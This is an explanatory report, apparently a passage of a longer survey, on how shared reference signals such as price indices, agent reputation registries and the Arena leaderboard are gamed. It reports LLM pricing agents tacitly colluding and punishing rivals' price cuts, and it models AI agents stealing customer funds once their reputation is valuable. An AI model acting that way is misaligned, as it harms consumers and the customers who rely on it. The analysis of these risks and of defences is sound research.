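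An index of GPU prices might not meet that threshold as easily. The draft index from CF Benchmarks can be based on quotes from as few as five providers, while a purchasing agent could collect a hundred. If all the quotes were equally noisy and their errors independent, the agent's own average would be twenty times as precise as the index. Making the index slightly more precise would then do harm for any r between about 0.56 and 0.94. The basic model assumes that agents' errors don't overlap, but in practice they would, because the agents would ask many of the same suppliers.

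The welfare result also assumes that one agent's gain from matching others is another's loss. That fits traders guessing what other traders will pay, but not the lab and the reseller, which both gain when they choose the same index. Where matching is valuable in itself, putting extra weight on the public number may be worth the lost accuracy.

Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found the same overweighting in a broad class of models, where agents who gain by acting alike respond more strongly to public information and so make the whole economy more volatile. Morris and Shin add that agents who give little weight to their own research have less reason to pay for it. An owner may sensibly save money by telling an agent to skip the supplier survey and use the index, but if every owner does this, nobody is left to notice when the index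 is wrong.

### Prices that hold up collusion

Competing sellers gain if they all charge a high price, but each is tempted to undercut the others. Visible prices make undercutting less attractive because rivals can respond to it.

The simulated duopoly that Lee and Park used, in which a unit costs $1.00 to make, shows how strong this effect can be. Assume customers could buy up to about 100 units a round in total. If both sellers charge $1.92, the price that maximizes their joint profit, each earns about $34 a round. A seller that cuts its price to $1.66 earns $41 while its rival earns $20. If the rival responds and both end up at the competitive price of $1.47, each earns $22. The undercutter gains about $7 in the first round and loses more than $11 in every round of the price war, so even one round of certain retaliation can make the cut unprofitable. The cut would be much more attractive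 if the rival couldn't see the price.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs using Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, can learn to charge more than the competitive price. The programs kept the price up by punishing a rival's cut with lower prices for several rounds, then returning to the earlier price. Nobody had instructed them to cooperate. But they needed very long training, and a competitor could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether any business would use them.

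Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Neither was told how demand worked or that its rival was a program. The two could communicate only through their prices.

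Fish and colleagues tested two instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Neither mentioned cooperation. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to what a monopolist owning both firms would earn. When asked, agents with the first instruction also said that lower prices sell more.

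The agents' notes suggest that fear of price wars is part of the explanation, though probably only part, since just 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned one. Of those, 221 were about avoiding a price war, and most came from agents with the first instruction. To check whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In the ordinary runs, agents also tended to answer a rival's price cut with a cut of their own that faded over several rounds, much as Calvano's programs did.

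The result held when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, and when the two sellers used different algorithms. But in Lee and Park's version of the market, while the three commercial models also earned more than competitive profits when nobody edited their reports, four small open models earned less. The danger may therefore be greater with more capable models, which businesses are more likely to use.

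These findings are awkward for regulators because nearly any owner would write an instruction to maximise long-run profit. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US antitrust official, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

The harm also depends on what administrators publish. If there are only two sellers, each can work out the other's price exactly from the average, since it knows its own. With fifteen equally weighted sellers, a 30% cut by one moves the average by only 2%, and the others can't tell who made it. Publishing every seller's quote would help outsiders catch manipulation, as publishing the daily LIBOR submissions did, but it would also help the sellers police one another.

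### Shared pricing software

Landlords who use the same pricing software may be able to align their rents without watching one another. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to many of the largest US apartment owners. The US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on nonpublic information shared by competing landlords, and that some of its features limited rent cuts and aligned prices between competitors. The alleged harm did not require anyone to submit a false rent, and accurate data would be more useful for aligning prices than false data.

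In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage's software from using competitors' nonpublic data to set current rents. Any nonpublic data used to train the company's models would have to be at least 12 months old, and the models couldn't estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and accept a court-appointed monitor. According to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*, the deal included no monetary penalty.

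In a separate case, renters filed class actions in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October 2026, as Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. A settlement does not establish that the software raised rents, or by how much. Other cases continue. A group of states argued that the federal settlement did not end their own lawsuit, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia's trial, which had been set for March 2027, has been postponed, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

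The duopoly above helps explain the 12-month rule. Year-old rents can help a model learn what tenants generally pay, but they can't show that the building across the street cut its rent last week. But the federal terms deal mainly with nonpublic data. Software could presumably still respond to competitors' advertised rents, and the agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues had only their rival's visible prices to go on.

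### Similar models, similar mistakes

Averaging many opinions works well when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested whether this applies to a crowd of language models. Ten agents, all running Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, traded on questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, each with one right answer and one wrong one.

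The agents tended to be right together and wrong together. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means that one agent's mistake tells you nothing about another's and 1 means that they always fail together. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is roughly

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are therefore worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4 forecasters, and even a million would be worth no more than 1/0.7, which is also about 1.4. In the experiment, Begin and colleagues increased the number of agents from 5 to 40 without improving accuracy. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a gap small enough to be chance. An outsider who sees ten agents push a price towards certainty could easily take it for ten confirmations.

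Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training step that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer people prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 before the step to 0.80 after it in a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%, so developers have good reason to keep the step even though it makes agents more alike.

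Mixing models helped, as agents from different model families had a correlation of about 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving agents of the same model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. These are small models from 2024 and 2025 answering questions that many people get wrong, so the correlation may be lower on other subjects. Agents that read different documents before they trade would probably also be less correlated.

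### Bubbles and runs

The case for mixing models is weaker when agents have to predict one another instead of an outside fact. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave 15 language models a classic experiment in which human traders often create bubbles. Six agents forecast the price of an asset that pays an average dividend of 3 per period, while cash earns 5% interest. The asset is therefore worth 3/0.05 = 60. But the price in each period depends on what the agents expect in the next:

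price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

If all the agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is 98.1, and each earns about 93% of the maximum reward for accuracy, although the asset is worth far less. A forecast far from the asset's value can therefore be nearly accurate if every agent shares it. To stay accurate over time, the agents would have to keep adjusting their forecasts together, because dividends and interest pull the price gently back towards 60.

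When all six agents in a market used the same model, the results varied widely from model to model. Some of the most capable models settled on the true value of 60. Some of the weaker ones avoided bubbles without behaving rationally, and others created bubbles much like those of human traders. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the true value, for at least three periods. Earlier studies had mostly found that language models form fewer bubbles than people do, and one called them "textbook-rational".

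When Saxena and colleagues mixed different models, the price in identical set-ups sometimes stayed at 60 and sometimes went through repeated bubbles, even if only a minority of the agents were models that formed bubbles on their own. The stronger models didn't reliably bring the price back, and they began following trends when they faced agents that did. Gemini 3 Flash seemed to reason about what the others would do and earned more as a result, but it also made the price more volatile. So a model that behaves sensibly in a market of its own copies may add to a bubble in a mixed market, and a regulator can't judge the risk by testing models separately.

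Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, studied a run on a mutual fund. Investors can take their money out early or stay until the fund's investment matures. The fund sells assets at a loss to pay those who leave, and the remaining investors bear that loss. Suppose 100 investors each put in 1, the fund must sell 1.5 worth of assets to pay out 1, and the investment will return 20%. An investor who stays gets 1.2 if everybody else stays. If 40 others leave, the fund has 40 left for 60 investors, and each gets 40/60 × 1.2 = 0.8, less than the 1 paid to those who left. So an investor does best by doing what the others do, unless the investment is very strong or very weak.

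Q-learning investors coordinated well in this game, but this became dangerous when the investment could default. They then withdrew far too often, even though its average return was unchanged. Anand and colleagues suggest that an investor that has lost money by staying learns to avoid staying, and so never finds out that staying usually pays off. Many investors that learned this way could cause a run on a sound fund without any false news about it.

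Investors running on a language model were steadier. They calculated the average return and ignored the default risk, as the theory says they should. But when the right choice depended on the others, they made different predictions about what the others would do, and only some withdrew. They had all received the same instructions, so this result contrasts with the strong correlation Begin and colleagues found. Copies of one model may make the same factual mistake and still form different guesses about one another.

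The language models acting as investors coordinated better with less precise information. When every investor was given the exact strength of the fund's investment, some withdrew and others stayed if that strength was in the middle range. When each had only its own noisy estimate, they formed a common belief about the others and withdrew at close to the threshold that the theory predicts. Publishing a more precise figure on the fund's health could therefore make it harder to predict how many of these investors would leave.

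## How are reputation scores gamed when new identities are cheap?

Faking a price usually costs money, but submitting a false rating can cost less than a cent, and one person can create a thousand accounts to submit more. Security researchers call this use of many false identities to gain influence a Sybil attack. When new identities are cheap, a seller that has cheated can also escape its bad record by opening a new account.

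### What a good record protects

A reputation score keeps a seller honest if a good record brings future income that cheating would destroy. In the 1990s, an eBay seller sent a buyer whose purchase had gone wrong a check for more than the item's price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. The seller evidently valued a clean record more than the sale.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how this incentive changes when anyone can get a new name for free. In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. A share α of the players leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up each name's history, but no one can tell a veteran with a new name from a newcomer.

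If players can't change names, they can sustain honesty with a simple rule: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. This rule fails when new names are free, because a player can cheat in every round and return in the next as a trusted newcomer. The players could instead all threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one vandal or one typing error would end all cooperation.

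A sturdier rule makes newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating even though veterans sometimes cheat them. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains 1 now and has a 90% chance of playing the next round, starting over as a newcomer. This cheating is deterred only if a newcomer's first round is worth at least 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 less than a veteran's round. Veterans can create that gap by cheating newcomers about 58% of the time. A newcomer then loses 0.05 on average in the first round, while a veteran earns 1.06.

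The dues lower average earnings by α/(2 − α), or about 5% in this example. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers therefore lose out because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. On eBay, new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When strangers traded collectible cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send the card first.

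### When a better reputation is more tempting to spend

In that model, every meeting offers the same gain from cheating. But in most markets a good record attracts more business, so a seller with a good record can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that can keep serving customers honestly or take their money and start again with a poor record.

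Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of customers' money each period. It keeps a 6% fee and could steal 70% of the money. It values a payment next period at 90% of the same payment now. Staying honest earns $60 a period, which is worth 60/(1 − 0.9) = $600 today, and stealing brings $700. For an agent that handles only $100 a period, honesty is worth $60 and stealing brings $70. If starting again costs $50 and the new identity earns very little, only the large agent steals.

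In general, the temptation grows with reputation when

θ > f/(1 − β),

where θ is the share the agent can steal, f is its fee and β is the value it puts on a payment one period later. Here 0.7 is greater than 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. If customers came more often, so that β was 0.95, the threshold would be 1.2. No agent can steal more than everything, so a better reputation would then always make it more honest.

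The condition holds for reputations that change slowly. When Gatta and colleagues let each rating change the score faster, the pattern no longer held for some combinations of score and track record. The model uses no data from real markets, but it does show that a buyer shouldn't treat a long, excellent record as a reason to hand over unlimited money. It also gives a reason to make scores fall sharply after a theft, because an agent that can keep its name and much of its record has more to gain from cheating than one that has to start from nothing.

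### A public registry for AI agents

A company that runs a marketplace can ban cheats and ask for proof of identity. ERC-8004 is a standard for markets in which no company does this. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts, and its contracts went live there on 29 January 2026. It has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes its services. The number is a token, and Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page says that its owner can transfer it, so a good record can presumably change hands too.
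- The reputation registry stores ratings. Each consists of a number and up to two labels for what it measures, such as uptime.
- The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work. For example, validators who have put down a deposit might run the job again.

In the first draft, an agent that accepted a job had to authorise the customer to rate it. The current version lets any account rate any agent, except accounts that own or operate that agent. Neither rule stops a seller from posing as its own customer. The current rule also lets a rival that has never bought anything leave a bad rating.

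The standard doesn't define an overall score, so each reader chooses which reviewers to count and in effect runs a private reference signal. The contract will return a plain average of the ratings from a chosen list of reviewers, and the standard warns that averaging over everybody invites Sybil attacks. It leaves it to other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust.

### What the registry contained

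*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first study to cover several blockchains, reports that no such layer of reviewer ratings existed yet. It covers every registration and rating on Ethereum and two blockchains with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026, for a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. The validation registry had not yet launched on any of the three.

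Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. The ratings used incompatible scales, including stars, percentages, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, so averaging them was meaningless. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who had first sent coins to each reviewer's account. A new account needs coins for transaction fees, so somebody with a thousand accounts has to fund them all. If the first funding of several accounts led back to the same source, on one chain or across chains, the researchers flagged the accounts as a candidate campaign and removed their ratings.

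| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Flagged ratings | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Agents that keep any rating | 1,312 (84.2%) | 954 (22.1%) | 3,770 (13.2%) |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared funder doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, because an exchange or platform may send many unrelated customers their first coins. Nookplot, a platform that sets up identities for others, registered 6,975 agents on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate accounts. Checking for shared funders can also miss campaigns, because a careful attacker would fund each account from a different source.

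The flagged accounts' behaviour makes it much more likely that they were coordinated, at least in the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, a single funder financed 20 accounts that wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the chain's total. Of these, 73% had the same score. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again.

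The purpose of this activity is less clear. The 20 accounts most often gave a score of 70, which is an odd choice for promoting an agent. Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some operators may only have been testing software or trying to make the registry look busy. On Ethereum, though, flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the agents that offered a service, compared with 26% of all rated agents, as one would expect if they were promoting agents that had something to sell.

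Xiong and colleagues didn't establish that a false score had cost anybody money, and there was little money to lose. Among agents on Base to which the researchers could attribute payments, the median had received 70 cents in total, which is still 259 times the cost of a false rating.

### One rating against 1,552

If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker adds one rating of x, the new mean is (nm + x)/(n + 1). To move the mean to a target t, the attacker submits

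x = (n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. An attacker could bring its score down to zero by submitting one rating of about −155,000 (−1,552 × 99.9). The contract would accept this, because it allows any number up to 10^38 in either direction. More honest ratings don't help, since the attacker can submit a larger negative number.

The obvious fix is to limit each rating to between 0 and 100. An attacker who wants to raise the mean from m to t then needs

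k = n(t − m)/(100 − t)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90. But few agents have many ratings. In the study, one rating of 100 was enough to lift the median agent to 90 on each chain, and at least 68% of agents needed five or fewer.

The cap protects the agent with 1,552 ratings better, but an attacker could still halve its score to 50 with 1,549 ratings of zero, which would cost about $4 at the median price on Base. A median would be harder to move than a mean, but the attacker could still control it by supplying about as many ratings as the honest reviewers did. Limiting each reviewer to one rating would stop cases like the account on Base that rated a single agent 1,181 times, so the attacker would use 1,549 accounts instead.

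### Counting some reviewers more than others

Another approach weights each rating by the reviewer's reputation. EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar and colleagues designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, starts from a few accounts that everyone trusts. Each account passes its trust on to the accounts it has rated well. At every step, a fixed share d of all trust returns to the starting accounts. The calculation repeats until the trust scores settle.

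Suppose a ring of false accounts rate only one another, and honest accounts pass a share s of their trust to the ring. The ring ends up with

(1 − d)s / [1 − (1 − d)(1 − s)]

of all trust. If d is 0.15 and s is 0.01, this is 5.4%. The number of accounts in the ring doesn't appear in the formula, so a thousand false identities get no more than ten would. But the ring still gets over five times the share that honest accounts gave it, because it passes nothing back. Its owner can earn that first 1% by doing some honest work.

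The method assumes that the starting accounts are honest and that somebody can choose them. It puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no standing until a trusted account rates them. It also only ranks accounts, so a buyer can't tell from a high score whether it is safe to pay $500 in advance.

Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of each group of accounts with a common funder. Their method needs no trusted starting accounts, but it might make unrelated customers of one exchange share a single vote.

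### Making a name expensive

Charging for new identities would make both Sybil attacks and fresh starts more expensive. Friedman and Resnick considered an entry fee for each new name. It works well if everybody values money equally, but a fee high enough to deter rich players can shut out poor ones. Suppose that a tenth of the players in their game leave each round, and that rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. Cheating gains a player 1, and a fee of F feels like 0.01F to a rich player. A cheater has a 90% chance of staying for another round and having to pay for a new name, so deterring rich players requires F to be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 111. A poor player would earn only about 10 during an average stay, so would not join.

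A deposit costs an honest agent less than a flat fee, because the agent gets the money back. If the agent from the earlier example had to deposit 20% of the money it handled, stealing $1,000 of business would bring it $700 − $200 = $500. If locking up the $200 cost it 3% a period, or $6, honest work would earn $54 a period. Those earnings would be worth $540 today, more than the $500 from stealing, so the agent would stay honest however much business it handled. The deposit grows with the business, so it is a smaller barrier to newcomers than a flat fee.

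Deposits require somebody to decide whether an agent cheated. Gatta and colleagues assume that a thief always forfeits its deposit, while Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees because these need no central authority to judge behaviour. Deposits can also lower the quality of honest work. In the model, a larger deposit never makes agents put more effort into their service and may make them put in less, because each customer is worth less to them.

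Friedman and Resnick proposed a name that each person can get only once per market. An intermediary checks the person's identity and certifies a pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. People who use such a name can't shed a bad record, and honest newcomers no longer have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to check the owner's identity, because an owner can make any number of copies of an agent. A more limited proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, links an agent's identities on several blockchains, and a penalty stays with the main identity even after the agent drops the linked one. If a new main identity is cheap, the owner can still start over with one.

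### Ratings that require a payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or task that the contract can verify. ERC-8004 already has a field for proof of payment, but nobody checks what reviewers put in it. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with a claimed payment were flagged, the same share as for ratings without any evidence.

A verified payment is better evidence, but a seller can still buy from itself. Sending $100 from one of its accounts to another costs it only the transaction fee. Fake sales become expensive only if someone else takes a cut. A 5% commission would add $5 to the cost of every $100 sale, real or fake.

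Verification is also difficult. Of 669 payment proofs on Base that identified a transaction, 668 led to the same shared account, which holds buyers' money until a job is done. The payment alone therefore doesn't show which agent earned it. Requiring proof of payment is a fairly small burden on honest newcomers, who need only one paying customer to get a first rating, though they would lose the benefit of reviews from free trials.

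### Limiting the loss

All these defences try to make the score more accurate. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) built a payment system that instead limits how much a buyer can lose when the score is wrong, and tested it on a simulated blockchain. Earlier systems had used the same idea against spam, vote fraud and dishonest sellers in online marketplaces, and AgentValve applies it to payments.

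Each agent sets a dollar limit for each agent it trusts, and a payment can go through only if enough trust connects the buyer to the seller. Suppose the lab's purchasing agent trusts a reseller for $150, and the reseller trusts a provider for $80. The lab can then pay the provider up to $80. While the job is open, the contract reserves $80 on both links so that no other payment can rely on it. If the lab reports success, the contract releases the $80 and adds a direct link of $80 from the lab to the provider. If the lab reports fraud, the contract removes the $80 from both links, which leaves the lab's trust in the reseller at $70 and the reseller's trust in the provider at zero.

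Suppose an attacker controls many identities, and honest agents have extended $20 to them in total. Every payment from an honest buyer to any of these identities must use part of that $20, so the attacker can put at most $20 of honest buyers' money at risk at once, however many identities it creates and however they rate one another. In tests with 10,000 false identities, the possible loss stayed at the limit, but it grew 10,000-fold under a simple rule that let buyers pay more to agents with more positive ratings.

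An attacker can also pose as a buyer and file false complaints, which destroy trust between honest agents. To limit the damage, the contract allows only short paths. If paths have at most six links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most $5 of trust.

The limit on losses assumes, as EigenTrust does, that a set of starting accounts is honest. It also covers only losses at a given moment. A seller that completes ten $50 jobs for one buyer earns $500 of that buyer's trust and can then take a $500 order and never fill it, a temptation Gatta and colleagues describe. If the buyer doesn't report the fraud before the deadline, the contract restores the trust and the seller can repeat the fraud.

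A new seller pays a nonrefundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so a seller that pays $50 can be trusted with $50 of customers' money. An attacker who enters this way can steal only as much as it paid until it earns more trust. An honest seller has to recover the fee from its profits, and one with little money may not be able to enter, as in Friedman and Resnick's example. New buyers don't pay this fee if they first buy from a seller that a starting account trusts directly.

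The system also blocks honest payments when trust is scarce. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between them. With paths of up to six links and up to four paths per payment, 41 succeeded. Another 44 would have failed with paths of any length, because there wasn't enough trust between buyer and seller. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with more links, nearly all the payments succeeded when the system allowed two paths of up to eight links each. Even when buyer and seller trust each other directly, each payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in fees on Ethereum, which is a lot if the job is worth less than a dollar.

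## How are evaluation scores gamed when agents choose by them?

A customer's rating describes one seller's past work, while an evaluation gives every model the same test, so buyers can compare models before paying for any of them. The score becomes a reference signal once buyers, or software acting for them, use it to choose. Suppose the lab's agent sends every coding job to the model ranked first on a public leaderboard. If thousands of agents do the same, a model that climbs from second place to first gains all their work, while one that climbs from ninth to eighth gains none. A developer may therefore earn a lot of money from the change that puts its model first, even though most changes in the score earn it nothing.

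The best-known leaderboard is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then finds the scores that best fit all the votes, assuming that a model with score A beats a model with score B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 2 points means winning 50.3%.

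Some people have a direct stake in the ranking. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* described contracts on the best AI model, which the exchange Kalshi settles by checking the leaderboard at the end of the year. Traders put around $20 million into AI prediction markets in August 2025, according to Raab's *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (2025). Arena itself had reached $100 million in annualised revenue from paid evaluations by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

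### Goodhart's law

A test score is useful because models that do well on the test usually do well at the work too. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in the 1970s that an observed regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart's more careful claim was that the link between two things tends to break when people use one to control the other, so how far a score can still be trusted depends on how people try to raise it.

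A score can be written as

score = ability + test-specific gains + luck,

where ability is how well the model does the buyer's work. A developer improves the model by raising the first term and games the test by raising the second or third. Suppose model A would complete 70% of the lab's jobs and scores 70. Model B would complete 66%, but it has had training that adds 8 points on this test and nowhere else, so it scores 74. An agent that routes by score sends everything to B, and four more jobs in every hundred fail. The score alone can't reveal this. A new test of the same skill that neither developer prepared for would, because B would drop to 66.

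Whether a higher score reflects gaming or real improvement depends partly on the buyer. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model gained little on other tasks. The higher score is an improvement for customers whose requests resemble those of Arena's visitors, but close to gaming for everyone else. Arena's operator objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would vote.

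### Publishing only the best attempt

Singh and colleagues also collected votes from the Arena website between January and March 2025 to see which unreleased models were on it. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. A developer could test many variants this way and publish only the best score.

This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's score is its true level plus random error, which depends on who happened to vote. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of several scores lies above the true level by the following amounts on average:

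| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

In early September 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly digest of the rankings, reported a margin of error of ±5 points for the top model after 27,189 votes. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 2.6 points. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so after 3,000 votes it would be about 7.7 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 15 points too high. The mid-November digest listed one model in joint 18th place with 1490 points and another in 7th with 1503. An error of 15 points would put the first model above the second, although a model with a real 15-point lead would win only 52% of votes.

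Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, as the operator was then called, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were consistent with one another. That is correct, but a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from this kind of error.

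The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing multiple variants added 50 to 100 points, but LMArena pointed out that this figure depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would fade to nothing as new votes came in. After 27,000 new votes, for example, the excess would be about 1 point. The harm is therefore mostly limited to the first weeks, though that is when a new model gets the most attention.

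LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, and that any developer could do it. The first point is partly right when the variants really differ. If their true levels varied as much as the error does, by 7.7 points, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 22 points above the average variant, and on average half of that lead would reflect a higher true level.

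### Rigging the votes

Attackers can also manipulate a vote-based leaderboard by casting false votes. Arena hides the models' names until a visitor has voted, but a model can still be identified from its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, sent the same prompts to 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words each one used. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised a given model's answers more than 95% of the time. Attackers could then vote for the model they wanted to promote whenever it appeared and skip all other votes.

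They simulated this on Arena's record of about 1.7 million past votes:

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts the attacker must submit |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs far more prompts than votes because its target model rarely comes up. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use the other prompts. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote against a close rival helps the target even when the target isn't in the comparison. With 20,000 rigged votes, voting only on the target's comparisons raised it by about 4 places on average, while voting on every comparison raised it by about 10. Min's and Huang's groups both worked on copies of the data, and Huang and colleagues reported that Arena's operators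 knew of no real attempts to rig the ranking.

Other attacks don't require dishonest votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when somebody adds extra models to the ranking. Suppose each model's score is its average win rate against the other models. Model A beats B 48% of the time and D 60% of the time, so it averages 54%. B beats A 52% of the time and D 70% of the time, so it averages 61% and ranks higher. Somebody then enters a model C that loses to A 80% of the time but to B only 60% of the time. A's average rises to 62.7% and B's falls to 60.7%, so A takes the lead, although B still wins 52% of their matchups.

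On a public set of 100,000 Arena votes, adding ten copies of the most helpful model raised some models by up to 15 places. Adding votes on prompts in a language that suits the favoured model worked about as well. When Fleisig and colleagues added votes on Hungarian prompts, one model rose from 33rd to 18th. Using both methods moved one model up 45 places. The number of false entries needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes, so the same attack on Arena's main ranking, which has more than five million votes, would take about fifty times as many.

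When the top models are nearly tied, changing a few votes can change which one ranks first. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing 3 of 57,477 votes changed the top model in one Arena dataset. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of votes could change the top rankings. These results are better evidence that first and second place were nearly tied than that three people could take over the leaderboard, because the researchers chose which votes to change using the whole dataset. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed votes at random, the overall order barely moved. An agent could avoid much of the problem by treating models within the margin of error as equal and choosing among them by price.

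Administrators can make rigging expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack costs about $440 without defences, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Logins and limits on votes per account force the attacker to obtain many accounts. Rejecting reused prompts forces it to train a new classifier for every prompt, at about $2.20 each, so moving from 5th place to 1st would cost around $450,000. However, a developer promoting its own model can avoid the training cost by checking Arena's answers against its own server logs.

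Administrators can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Min and colleagues got around such a detector by casting about 20% of their votes honestly, which cut the gain in rank by less than 15%. They also tested a defence that deletes votes contradicting the models' past win rates, but the model they were promoting still rose by at least 6 places.

### Leaked answers

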